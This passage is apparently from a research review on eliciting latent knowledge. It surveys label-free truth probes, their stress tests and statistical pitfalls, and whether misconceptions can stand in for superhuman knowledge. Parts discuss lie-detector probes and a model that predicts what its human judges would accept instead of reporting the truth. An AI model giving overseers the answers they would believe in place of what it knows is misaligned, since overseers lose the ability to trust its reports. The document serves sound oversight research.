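Canavan and colleagues built datasets where truth is harder to find. They tested CCS, PCA and "bootstrapped" prompting, which feeds a model's own predictions back to it as examples over several rounds. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it produces similarly accurate labels with much less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on correct labels for an easy task, here comparing two numbers, and then applies it to a harder one. All the experiments used Llama 3.1 base models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

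One group of datasets added a distracting feature to a choice between a right and a wrong solution to a math problem:

- When the prompt said that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- When one solution had extra punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their normal accuracy.
- When one solution was in the past or future tense, most stayed within 2 points.

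This ordering fits the idea that more salient features do more damage, but the researchers inferred salience from the damage rather than measuring it separately.

Another test used political statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the predictions of almost every method matched political leaning better than accuracy. In a similar test with online comments, the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, but most methods detected toxicity about as well or better. Naming the intended concept in the prompt therefore did not reliably make a method's predictions match that concept best.

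Unbalanced training data had mixed effects. With only wrong math solutions in the training set, CCS and PCA did as well as with a balanced set or better, which surprised the researchers. With only correct solutions, they did much worse. A harder dataset contained sequences of computer commands, some of which installed malware. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, every method except the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC of 0.75 or less for separating safe sequences from malicious ones. That probe, which doesn't use the unbalanced data, reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that label-free methods did poorly on these commands even with balanced data, because of features such as answer length.

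For questions without a correct answer, the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions. A good method should give confident scores to the math and middling scores to the politics. They measured this with the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences among the math solutions:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X)

G is the set of scores for math, and X is an equal mixture of the scores for math and politics. If the math and politics scores have the same average, and the variance is 0.16 for math and 0.01 for politics, relative confidence is 94%. If both variances are 0.16, it is 50%. Every method without labels for the task itself had a relative confidence below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the math.

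The researchers also trained some probes on the CCS loss together with the labeled number comparisons, hoping the labels would rule out irrelevant features. In addition, they tried ensembles, which combine the scores of many probes in case one of them has found the right concept. Both approaches helped on some datasets but not others. For example, ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods to favor accuracy over political leaning on the fact-checking data, but they didn't fix the problem with online comments.

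Neither approach has an obvious way to favor truth over popular belief. Labels for number comparisons can help rule out political leaning, but they fit a human-belief signal as well as they fit a truth signal, because people generally agree on which of two numbers is larger. One type of ensemble reverses any probe that disagrees with the current majority, so if most probes track popular belief, the ensemble will too.

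### Human belief as an untested rival

The stress tests included no popular misconceptions, and the professor in the math prompts is a poor substitute. Deleting a sentence from the prompt removes the invented professor's influence, but a popular misconception is in the model's weights and might affect every prompt. The professor's opinions were also random, while popular belief is right on most questions, so a label-free method could find popular belief instead of the truth and still have good overall accuracy.

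The test with political opinions came closest to involving a real human belief. According to the shorter account by Canavan and colleagues, bootstrapped prompting ended up labeling all the politically liberal answers as correct. It had apparently found a consistent human viewpoint and treated it as the truth. However, those questions had no right answers, so the method did not choose that viewpoint over the truth.

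### Truth as the easy answer on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA might seem to fill this gap, since its false answers are supposed to be popular. But the success of ICM there shows that it can overcome a salient human belief only if the belief was more salient than the truth for the model in question. Several results suggest the opposite for Llama 3.1:

- Shrivastava and colleagues showed the 70-billion-weight model four examples with random labels, and its accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points. Random labels contain no information about which answers are true. The examples probably made the task clearer, and the model then favored the true answers without help.
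- Before any examples, the quarter of its answers about which the model was most confident were also significantly more accurate than average. If the myths had stood out more than the truth, confident answers should have been wrong more often.
- Wen and colleagues started ICM with entirely wrong labels on the 8-billion-weight model, and its final accuracy fell only moderately. The search moved back toward the truth by itself, as it would if true labels were the easiest ones to predict.

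Shrivastava and colleagues accordingly describe all their datasets, including TruthfulQA, as idealized, with no common feature more salient than the correct answer.

How well label-free probes find truth on TruthfulQA can depend on the prompt. When Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla with a plain prompt, the probes did poorly, and the true and false answers didn't form visible clusters in the activations. Accuracy improved when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally and not to fall for common myths. Such an instruction may make truth more salient, but the person writing it has to suspect that the common answer is a myth.

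CCS's 63% accuracy on TruthfulQA likewise suggests that truth can stand out in a model's predicted labels even when a probe can't reliably find it in the activations. Llama's predicted labels strongly favored the truth once it had seen some examples. ICM's success on TruthfulQA shows that it can bring out the truth when a model already favors it. To learn whether a label-free method can overcome a popular belief, researchers would need misconceptions documented by surveys and evidence that the popular answer is easier to find in the model than the true one.

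## How can the choice of questions, labels and probes create a false success?

A "label-free" probe is trained without labels, but researchers still use known answers to choose questions, pick a layer of the model, decide which end of the probe's scale means "true", choose among several probes, and calculate a score. Each of these choices can raise the score on misconceptions, and most of them would be impossible if no person knew the answers.

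### Where known answers enter

The stress tests by Canavan and colleagues are a useful example because the paper states these choices openly.

| Step | What the researchers did | Is it possible for superhuman knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Kept math problems with one correct and one incorrect solution each | No |
| Training | Used no labels for the task itself | Yes |
| Picking a layer | Took the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified math problems | Only by borrowing a layer from questions with known answers |
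| Setting the sign | Took the direction with the higher AUROC | Only by using other questions |
| Choosing among methods | Set some variants aside after they didn't help on labeled math problems | Only by assuming that the result carries over |
| Scoring | Compared the predictions with correct labels on held-out questions | No |

Most of these choices favor the methods under test, which strengthens the paper's negative conclusions because the methods failed even with this help. A paper that reported a success with the same choices would have to show that the success didn't depend on them.

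Some of CCS's score on the unmodified problems may be luck, because the researchers picked the layer that maximized it. We should therefore expect a slightly lower score on any other version of the problems. But most methods lost little accuracy when the researchers changed a solution's tense or punctuation, so this luck probably explains little of the larger drop when a professor endorsed an answer.

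Burns and colleagues relied less on labels. They read the last layer of each model "for simplicity", trained CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which doesn't require known answers. They did use known answers to set the sign and to balance the labels in each dataset.

### How the sign can reverse a result

Setting a probe's sign, which means choosing which of its two outputs counts as true, can decide the whole result on misconceptions. In the earlier example of 100 statements, a probe that tracks popular belief gets the 80 ordinary statements right and the 20 misconceptions wrong. If a researcher sets the sign using the misconceptions, the probe's score on them goes from 0% to 100%, and a detector of popular belief looks like a perfect detector of truth.

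The remedy is to set the sign using the ordinary statements and not change it afterwards, so that the popular-belief probe keeps its score of 0%. Using labels this way is also legitimate when eliciting superhuman knowledge, because people will still be able to label simple facts.

Burns and colleagues suggested that conjunctions could set the probe's sign without labels. A true statement joined to a false one with "and" is false, so the end of the scale where such combinations land should mean "false". But someone who accepts one claim and rejects another also rejects the two together. Conjunctions would therefore give a popular-belief probe the same sign as ordinary facts do, and the probe would still fail on the misconceptions.

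Choosing a probe's sign separately for each test can raise its score, as one of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested shows. Its developers built it from a model's activations for "Yes" and "No" after the question "Are you being deceptive?" Because of their empirical results, they reversed the direction one would expect. Von Klinski and colleagues kept that reversed sign throughout. The table gives the probe's AUROC for truth on Llama 3.3 70B with that sign, and what it would have been with the better sign for each test.

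| Test | Fixed sign | Better sign for each test |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer after its own prompt | 0.196 | 0.804 |
| Both answers after the same character prompt | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Likelihood | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Character's belief | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Average | 0.490 | 0.812 |

With a fixed sign, the probe is no better than chance on average. With a free one, it looks like a fairly good detector.

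### Twenty probes that guess

Choosing among probes can create a success even when none of them contains any information. Suppose that 20 independent probes guess the answers to 100 yes-no questions. Each has a 2.84% chance of getting 60 or more right, so the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.0284)²⁰ ≈ 0.44

If the researcher may also flip each probe's sign, a probe with 40 or fewer right answers becomes one with 60 or more. This doubles the chance for each probe to 5.69%, and the chance for the group becomes

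1 − (1 − 0.0569)²⁰ ≈ 0.69

A researcher who tries five layers with four prompts already has 20 probes, and a set of misconceptions may be small. With only 20 questions, the chance that at least one of 20 independent, guessing probes gets 15 or more right is 34%, or 57% if the researcher can choose after seeing the results which of each probe's two outputs counts as "true". The real chance for 20 probes is lower because neighboring layers tend to give similar answers, but many experiments try more than 20.

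Held-out questions are the usual protection. The researcher picks the probe and its sign on one set of questions and then scores it on another. A probe that won by luck falls back to 50% on average, and has only a 2.84% chance of reaching 60 again on 100 new questions. Two conditions apply:

- The new questions have to be about different claims. TruthfulQA has several answers to each question, so a random split of the answers would put the brain myth in both halves. Canavan and colleagues avoided this in their data on computer commands by making sure that no task appeared in both the training and test sets.
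- The researcher can't go back and try another probe after a disappointing result. If they do, the held-out questions have become part of the selection.

A researcher with no spare questions can require a higher score instead. The best of the 20 probes must get at least 65 of 100 answers right to keep the chance that any probe passes by luck below 5%, or at least 66 if the researcher can also choose each probe's sign.

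The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper argues that studies of AI models are open to similar errors, and recommends comparing each result with the result of the same analysis in a case where there is no real effect.

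One way to do this is to shuffle the labels, so that they no longer have anything to do with the questions, and repeat the analysis. If a researcher does this B times and k of the repeats score at least as high as the real analysis, the estimated probability of getting such a score by chance is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A test with shuffled labels has to repeat the whole search. Suppose the best of the 20 guessing probes scored 60%, with its sign chosen to give the higher score. If the researcher repeats the search over all 20 probes and both signs with 100 sets of shuffled labels, about 69 of the repeats will do at least as well, and p is about 0.69. If they test only the winning probe with its sign fixed, about three repeats will do as well, and p is about 0.04, which wrongly suggests that the probe does better than chance.

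The simplest protection is to write down the layer, prompt, type of probe, rule for the sign and method of scoring before seeing any results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this practice, called pre-registration, which psychologists adopted after many of their findings failed to replicate.

### Random probes and random networks

The calculation above assumes that an uninformed probe scores 50% on average. Fabien Roger, who later co-wrote the stress tests, found that this isn't always true for CCS. He ran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, two of the models in the original experiments, and also scored untrained probes with random weights. On some easy datasets, the untrained probes averaged 75%.

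A free choice of sign explains only part of this. On 400 questions, the usual size of a test set in the original CCS experiments, a guessing probe with a free sign averages about 52%. A random probe does better because almost any direction picks up some of the difference between the activations for true and false answers if that difference is strong. About half of the random probes point the wrong way, so their average would be close to 50% without the flip. Flipping those probes makes the whole set moderately good.

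Trained CCS probes still did better than random ones. One of the method's developers replied to Roger that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes do so well on most models and datasets. Roger had also used labels to select his datasets, keeping only those on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, where truth is easy to read. Canavan and colleagues included random probes as a baseline in their experiments, which shows how much the training added.

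Roger also tested whether CCS finds one particular direction. After training a probe, he trained another that had to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on for 20 rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, it was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second. Twenty usable directions count against Burns's view that a model has only a few truth-like features.

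The developer who replied was less worried. If true and false answers form two well-separated clusters, many different boundaries can separate them, and all 20 probes might give nearly the same answers. Roger had also found that the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% when he removed the single direction from the average false activation to the average true one. The developer thought this might mean there was only one truth-like feature. But another reader got the same result with made-up data in which two independent features each predicted the label, so the experiment doesn't settle how many such features a model has.

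For misconceptions, whether the probes agree matters more than the number of directions. Twenty probes could give the same answers to ordinary questions but split on the brain myth, some giving the true answer and others the popular one. A researcher with an answer key could report the score of whichever probe did best on the misconceptions, but nobody could pick the best probe this way for superhuman knowledge. The average score of all 20 would be a fairer estimate of how well the method works. Researchers can also count how often the probes disagree without knowing the right answers, even on questions beyond human ability. Frequent disagreement would be a warning, but probes that agree could all be wrong.

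Besides random probes, researchers can use random networks as a baseline. They keep a model's design but replace its learned weights with random ones, then train an ordinary probe on the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this with BERT, an early language model, using 1,000 sentences from movie reviews and 100 random versions of the network. Probes on every layer of the real BERT were clearly better than guessing at detecting whether a review was positive, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks.

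A network with random weights has learned nothing about movies, but its activations still depend on the words in the sentence, and a probe can use that. The same could happen on TruthfulQA, where true answers begin with "No" more often than false ones. If a probe on a random network can separate true answers from false ones, it must be using such cues. Only the trained model's advantage over the random network is evidence of anything the model has learned.

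### Only debunked misconceptions enter a dataset

Better statistics can't correct for questions that were never in the dataset. Nobody can add a belief to a list of misconceptions until someone has found out that it is false. A Victorian doctor compiling popular errors about health would probably have counted it as a fact that bad air spreads cholera. Today's lists must have similar gaps wherever experts share the public's mistake.

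Suppose people share 100 false beliefs and experts have debunked 60 of them. A dataset of misconceptions can contain only those 60. A method that recovers the truth only when the model's training text includes a correction could score 100% on the dataset and still fail on the other 40, which most resemble superhuman knowledge. Collecting more debunked claims wouldn't reveal this failure.

Some of the missing 40 may be labeled "true" among the dataset's ordinary facts. A probe that correctly classified one of them as false would lose a point.

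### Filtering by the model's own answers

Researchers who want to study falsehoods may also look for questions that a model gets wrong, as TruthfulQA did with GPT-3. If they keep only those questions, the model's accuracy is 0% by construction, and a probe that guesses at random beats it by 50 points. A fair comparison must also include the questions the model got right, where the same probe loses by 50 points.

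Von Klinski and colleagues filtered in the opposite direction, discarding questions on which the ordinary assistant disagreed with the correct answer. They took five answers to each question from the assistant to check that its position was stable. They also kept only questions that worked for all three of their models. The final dataset has 8,916 responses. Each model answered each question twice, once as the assistant and once as a character, so the dataset covers 1,486 questions.

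The filter suits the study's stated purpose of testing whether lie detectors can recover knowledge that a model demonstrably has but contradicts while playing a role. Without the filter, a low score could mean either that the probe failed or that the model never learned the answers.

The same filter, however, makes a test of eliciting latent knowledge too easy to pass. Suppose an assistant answers 60 out of 100 misconceptions correctly, and a probe only predicts what the assistant would say when asked normally. The probe scores 60% on the full set and 100% on the 60 questions that pass the filter. The filter discards the 40 questions that the assistant answers incorrectly, which are the ones where a probe would be most useful.

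Researchers could still use part of the filter for superhuman knowledge. Even without knowing whether an answer is right, they can check that a model gives it five times and has no evident incentive to lie. But they couldn't remove the questions on which that stable answer is false, because nobody would know which ones those were.

### Wrong, disputed and outdated labels

So far the answer key itself has been correct. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a measurement that can go wrong, much like an answer in a survey. They write the label that person i gives to item j on occasion t as

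Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the true label and the other terms are errors. The last term, σᵢⱼₜ, covers momentary slips, as when a tired person marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as false. The term ρᵢ covers a person's lasting tendencies, such as a lack of medical knowledge, and βⱼ covers difficulties with the item itself, such as ambiguous wording.

These errors call for different remedies. Asking the same person again reduces momentary slips, and asking more people reduces the effect of individual tendencies, but neither removes an error that comes from the item itself. A popular misconception behaves like an item error because it pushes most labelers the same way. An ambiguous claim does too, but the problem is in the question. For tasks that depend on interpretation, Chew and colleagues also allow more than one valid label. A researcher who labels an ambiguous claim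 simply "true" or "false" may penalize a probe for a defensible answer.

Labels can also become outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2023 benchmark that still lists China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. A model is therefore marked correct for repeating the old belief and wrong for answering India.

They used a language model to find questions whose answers can change over time, then searched the web for current answers in July 2025. In TruthfulQA, 160 of the 817 questions (19.58%) had answers that could change. The benchmark's answer differed from the current one on 59 of these (36.88%), about 7% of the whole benchmark. Of the eight models they tested, the most affected was GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. It gave the current answer to 82 of the 160 questions, but 37 of those answers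 counted as wrong under the benchmark's key.

These figures are probably too high. When people checked 105 of the search results, 89.5% were accurate, and the checkers agreed only moderately. At that rate, about 17 of the 160 "current" answers would be wrong, and some of the 59 mismatches would be search errors. The figures also cover every kind of question whose answer can change, so they don't show how many labels on misconceptions are outdated.

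Wrong labels lower the score of a good probe. If a probe is right with probability a and a fraction e of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the accuracy that a researcher measures is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Measured accuracy includes questions where the probe and the key are both wrong and therefore agree. If the probe is right on 90% of questions (a = 0.9) and the key is wrong on 10% (e = 0.1), measured accuracy is 82%. A perfect probe would score 90%, because the researcher would count its correct answers as mistakes on the 10% of questions where the key is wrong.

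On misconceptions, errors in the answer key may well be related. Take the 20 misconceptions from the earlier example, and suppose the labelers who wrote the key believed five of them. A truth probe would score 75%, a popular-belief probe 25%, and a probe that predicts what the labelers think 100%. A researcher who keeps the probe with the best score would choose the one that imitates the labelers over the one that reads the truth.

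A researcher can look for wrong labels by rechecking the questions on which a probe and the answer key disagree, but rechecking only those will make the probe's score too high. Suppose a probe is right on 70 of 100 questions, 10 labels are wrong, and the probe's errors are unrelated to the label errors. The probe agrees with the key on 66 questions, including 3 where both are wrong. Rechecking the 34 disagreements finds 7 where the probe was right. Correcting those labels raises its score to 73%, above its true accuracy of 70%, because the 3 shared errors still count as correct. To avoid this, the researcher also has to recheck a random sample of the agreements, and whoever does the checking shouldn't know the probe's answers.

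## Is a truth that experts have published like a truth nobody knows?

The model's training text usually contains the refutation of a misconception, so a method that gets the brain question right may be recovering what a minority of human writers say. No text states a truth that nobody knows, so a model can only arrive at it by working it out from other things it has learned.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which Burns co-wrote, calls this problem "pretraining leakage". The paper trains strong models on labels from weaker ones, to imitate people supervising a model that knows more than they do. It warns that today's models may have seen the tested abilities demonstrated in their training text, whereas future models may never see superhuman abilities demonstrated. Abilities a model has never observed may be harder to elicit, so the paper's results could be too optimistic. It also includes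 a small experiment in which weak labels elicited an ability the model had not explicitly observed in pretraining.

### Recall and inference

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* separates recall from inference while keeping the subject the same. A model needs one fact to judge "The city of Paris is in France", but it needs five such facts and a count to judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". The facts are in any atlas, but probably nobody has ever written down the answer for that particular list.

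On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single facts also worked on negated facts and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but they did much worse on the five-city lists. Training on a slightly harder task didn't help. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the five-city lists themselves reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about the answer that the two-city probe didn't detect.

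Transfer in the opposite direction was much better. Probes trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple facts about cities. The proxy depends on transfer from recall to inference, where the probes failed. The researchers could fix the failure by training on labeled lists, but that fix won't work for superhuman knowledge because nobody can label it.

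The best layer to probe also differed. Probes could read single facts from the early and middle layers, but counts and arithmetic only from later ones. A researcher who picks a layer because it works on misconceptions might be reading the activations before the model has finished an inference.

These models had 2 to 9 billion weights, and none was a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the drop.

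Jayabahu got better transfer on an easier inference. In the variant where the model works out the secret bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on two of the four versions of the task had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two. But all four versions require the same comparison, and Jayabahu accepts that the result doesn't test transfer to other inferences.

One reason for the difference between recall and inference may be how models learn to represent truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network on data in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The network first memorized individual facts. Over a longer period, it then learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line in its activations, which improved its predictions of what came next. If large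 models also build their truth feature by checking statements against memorized facts, the feature may not respond to claims the model has memorized nothing about.

### Burns's worries and hypotheses

Burns guessed that only much stronger language models would represent both their own view and what a human would say. He saw three ways Contrast-Consistent Search might still fail on such models. First, the method might not be reliable enough, though he thought further work could fix this. Second, a model might never connect its superhuman knowledge to sentences. He compared this to MuZero, a game-playing program whose concepts have no link to language. Third, a model trained on human text would presumably still represent what people would say, and the method might find that instead of the model's own view.

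Burns imagined a prompt that lists very hard questions, each followed by its correct answer, though no person knows any of the answers. A good enough predictor should continue the list with more correct answers if it knows them. To do this, it has to keep track of whether the text so far is true, much as it keeps track of whether a review is positive. Burns put the probability at about 75 to 80% that a stronger model would represent the truth of such claims, or that developers could easily get it to, for example with a suitable prompt. Most of that probability came from the second possibility.

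Nobody could write the prompt he imagined, because writing it requires an answer key that nobody has. Burns instead suggested a prompt that makes the model think its text might come from a truthful author with superhuman knowledge.

For the worry about human belief, he offered four hypotheses:

1. A model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them, for example by finding one consistent feature and then searching for others that don't correlate with it.
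3. One of these features is whether a claim is actually true.
4. Researchers can work out which one it is without labels.

Picking one feature out of n takes log₂ n bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-no question. Burns usually imagined one to three bits remaining, or two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, didn't seem very different to him.

One reader thought this far too optimistic and gave a counterexample. Suppose a model stores each of d facts along its own direction. A linear probe can then classify each fact as true or false independently of the others and still give every negation the opposite classification. There are 2ᵈ such probes, so picking the right one takes d bits, as many as labeling every fact by hand. The reader didn't expect real models to be quite like this. But they might store facts in groups, such as the claims one political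 party accepts, and the reader thought hundreds of bits might still be needed. In that case the fourth hypothesis would need a great deal of information from sources other than labels.

### Confident on misconceptions, undecided beyond human knowledge

Burns proposed a way to tell the last two candidates apart if only the model's own view and what a human would say remain. Researchers would choose questions so hard that people have no opinion about them. The human-belief signal should then be near 50/50, while the model's own view should be confident one way or the other.

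The human-belief signal gives a misconception a high probability even though it is false. The table shows the probability that each signal might give to two false claims, and the Contrast-Consistent Search loss of a probe that reads that signal.

| False claim | Human belief | Truth | Loss, belief probe | Loss, truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use only 10% of their brains. | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
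| A claim that no person can judge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

The two probes still have the same loss on the brain myth, but the truth probe's loss is a hundred times lower on the claim that nobody can judge. Contrast-Consistent Search could therefore fail on every misconception and still choose correctly between these two signals on questions beyond human knowledge, in which case the misconception test would underestimate the method.

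A method designed around misconceptions can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a researcher notices that the right answer to a misconception is always the unpopular one, and builds a readout that reverses popular belief. The readout gets every misconception right. But when people can't judge a claim, popular belief is at 0.5, and reversing it also gives 0.5, which doesn't indicate whether the claim is true. Testing the readout on ordinary facts would reveal the flaw, because it would get them all wrong.

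A readout that mixes truth with popular belief is harder to expose, but it may also do less harm. The earlier probe has the score s = at + bh, where a = 0.6 is the weight of truth and b = 0.4 is the weight of popular belief. A true statement scores 1 if people believe it, 0.2 if they reject it, and 0.6 if they are undecided, since h is then 0. Claims on which people have no opinion are therefore easier for the probe than misconceptions, as long as the truth signal is still there. If the model never computes a truth signal for such claims, the truth term is 0 and so is the score, however well the probe did on misconceptions.

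But another reader pointed out to Burns that people may be confidently wrong about a question that is beyond them when they think they have all the relevant information. The tampered camera in ARC's thought experiment is such a case. Misconceptions resemble these cases more than they resemble questions on which people have no view. Burns answered that researchers can identify the model's own view using only questions on which people have no real opinion. That would solve the problem if the feature they identify also tracks the truth where people are confidently wrong.

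The proposal also relies on confidence as a sign of the model's own view, but existing probes are often confident when they shouldn't be, for example about political opinions and invented cities. With more than two candidates, a confident feature might also represent something other than truth. Burns considered a model that also represents what a misaligned AI system would say, and this feature would be just as confident as the truth feature on hard questions. He thought researchers could still tell the two apart, because the features that reveal when such a system lies should be easier to find in its own representations, but he only sketched this idea.

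### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, agreed with much of this but thought that Burns had put too much weight on the absence of labels. In his view, the important factor is how simply a model represents truth. If truth lies along a single direction in the activations, reporting it is much simpler than working out which answers would look true to a human judge, so training with labels should also find the honest answer, provided that it favors simple solutions. If truth has no simple representation, leaving out the labels may not help, because many label-free methods also depend on such a representation.

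Christiano thinks a method is more likely to work if researchers add whatever labels they have. But if it works only with those labels, he thinks they should assume it has overfitted, meaning that it has learned the labeled examples without learning the general rule.

He was less worried than Burns about other truth-like features, because he expected stricter consistency checks to eliminate any that were as simple as a linear probe. He was most worried that a model's superhuman knowledge might have no simple connection to sentences. A language model may have a simple feature for truth because it learns from sentences written by people, many of them true. He therefore thought game-playing systems, which have no such training, would be a harder test.

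Christiano said he was much less clear about why a model that understands things people don't would represent claims about them simply. He did not find Burns's argument about the imagined prompt very convincing here, since a model can use its knowledge to predict text without making the truth easy to read. He still thought the core hypothesis was more likely than not: that reporting the truth is simpler for a model than giving whatever answer minimizes its training loss, at least for some time after models pass human level. He said that testing this was a priority, and he liked the experiments with Contrast-Consistent Search partly because they tested it.

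### When human concepts don't fit the model's

Christiano had earlier described how a model that doesn't try to imitate people's mistakes may still represent the world in terms that don't match human concepts. For example, it might track bacteria, while the people asking the questions know only that Alice is sick and that sickness comes and goes unpredictably. Answering them requires translating the model's state of the world, s′, into a state that people can understand, s.

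Christiano compared two ways of doing this:

- The intended way uses a direct map c, so that s = c(s′). If someone has hacked a camera to show a cat, the model's state includes the hack, and c translates it into "the camera is showing a false picture".
- The indirect way first works out what people would observe, then asks what they would infer from it. It starts from the hacked camera, arrives at a video of a cat, and concludes that there is a cat in the room.

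The indirect way needs only a description of how people think the world works and how that produces what they see, with no map between the two sets of concepts. Christiano worried that this might be simpler than specifying c, so that training which favors simple solutions would produce the indirect way. He wasn't confident in the argument, and suggested several possible remedies, such as requiring similar situations to get similar translations. If the hack were slightly clumsier and left a visible glitch, the indirect way would change its answer from "there is a cat" to "something is wrong with the camera", while the intended way would give nearly the same answer in both cases.

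Testing on misconceptions leaves out almost all of this problem. People refuted the brain myth in ordinary words like "brain" and "percent", which the model learned from people. Both the myth and its correction use concepts that people already understand, so a probe can succeed without any difficult translation. A question about bacteria would test the translation if it were put to people who had never heard of them.

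A correct translation also leaves out anything people have no concept for. Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem, because what is left out might be the danger. He later tentatively concluded that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand, and that people could ask about those consequences.

### Statements about things that don't exist

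Researchers have also tested statements that are unlikely to appear in models' training data. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used statements with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A program generated the names from letter patterns, and the researchers removed any that matched real things in databases or web searches. For comparison, they used statements about fictional places, medicines and words that probably do appear in training data, such as Bikini Bottom, the underwater city in a cartoon series. No statement in either set is true of the real world.

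The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabeled one group of invented or fictional statements as "true", retrained the probe, and measured the share of real truths it no longer accepted, which they call the retraction rate. In a matching experiment with prompts, they put 100 of the relabeled statements before a question about a real fact and checked whether the model still called the fact true.

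Across 21 models, the probes hardly changed. Median retraction rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. The models' own answers changed far more, especially after statements with invented names.

| Statements placed in the prompt | Retraction, cities | Retraction, word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names patterned on real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with names patterned on fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
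| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

The results for the probes and the answers are not cleanly comparable, because relabeling a probe's training data is a different intervention from filling a prompt with nonsense. Still, relabeling unfamiliar claims barely affects how a probe classifies familiar truths, which is encouraging for recall.

The original probe learned to reject the invented statements, while the retrained one learned from data in which some of them were labeled true. The two still agreed on nearly all the familiar truths that the original had accepted. A good score on familiar facts may therefore be weak evidence of how a probe will treat claims unlike any in the training text.

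The study can't show whether a probe recovers an unpublished truth, because the invented statements have no truth to recover. Norminsk doesn't exist, so the best a model can do is withhold judgment, whereas a model with superhuman knowledge of a real question would have worked out an answer. Dies and colleagues also had no access to the models' training text, so they estimated how familiar each statement was. The models gave the invented names the lowest probabilities, which supports the estimate.

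Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) went on to measure how well a model's acceptance of a claim holds up alongside other claims, in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. For every other claim that the model doesn't reject, they check whether the first claim's probability, given that other claim, stays above a threshold. If it does for 150 out of 200 other claims, the first claim's stability is 0.75. Median stability across 12 models was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines.

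Among claims with similar probabilities, the less stable ones usually moved more when a user kept challenging the model. This held in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. A truth that a model has inferred could likewise get the same probe score as a published fact but have less support from the rest of what it has learned. The study doesn't test this, since all three subjects consist of recorded facts.

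### The best case for the proxy

The proxy works best if a model has one truth feature for both familiar and unfamiliar claims. The model might classify one claim using a memorized correction and another through a long inference, but it would represent both results along the same direction in its activations. A method that finds this direction using misconceptions would then also work on questions that no person can answer. Burns's argument gives a reason to expect such a feature, because a model that tracks whether a text is true can use the result in the same way however it was computed.

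Some evidence suggests that models represent the truth of familiar claims on different subjects with a shared feature. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the probes of Marks and Tegmark could have transferred between subjects by picking up on wording alone. A classifier trained only on the words of statements about cities, with and without "not", was 50% accurate on negated statements about Spanish-English translations. Probes trained on the same city statements were 96% accurate on that test for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights and 99% accurate for one with 70 billion. Ying and colleagues also found directions that work across several kinds of truth.

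But transfer can fail even between closely related claims. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another was then tested on statements that one number is smaller. It was only 7% accurate on the 13-billion-weight model and 55% accurate on the larger one. A probe that is right 7% of the time has found a strong signal, but has true and false reversed. Without labels for the new statements, its user would see confident answers and have no sign that nearly all of them were wrong.

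Researchers can predict such failures if they have labels for both subjects. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each kind of truth and compared the probes' directions, using a similarity measure that accounts for how the activations vary. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred. To make the same prediction for superhuman knowledge, they would need to train a second probe on claims that no person can label.

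## Can right answers on checkable questions rule out a model that predicts its judges?

To get the truth out of a model, developers can use a probe, or they can train the model itself to answer questions. They can reward it for right answers only on questions that somebody can check. As long as the people checking are right, a model that predicts their verdicts earns the same reward as one that reports what it represents as true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through this problem in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of the guarded diamond.

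### How training can produce a human simulator

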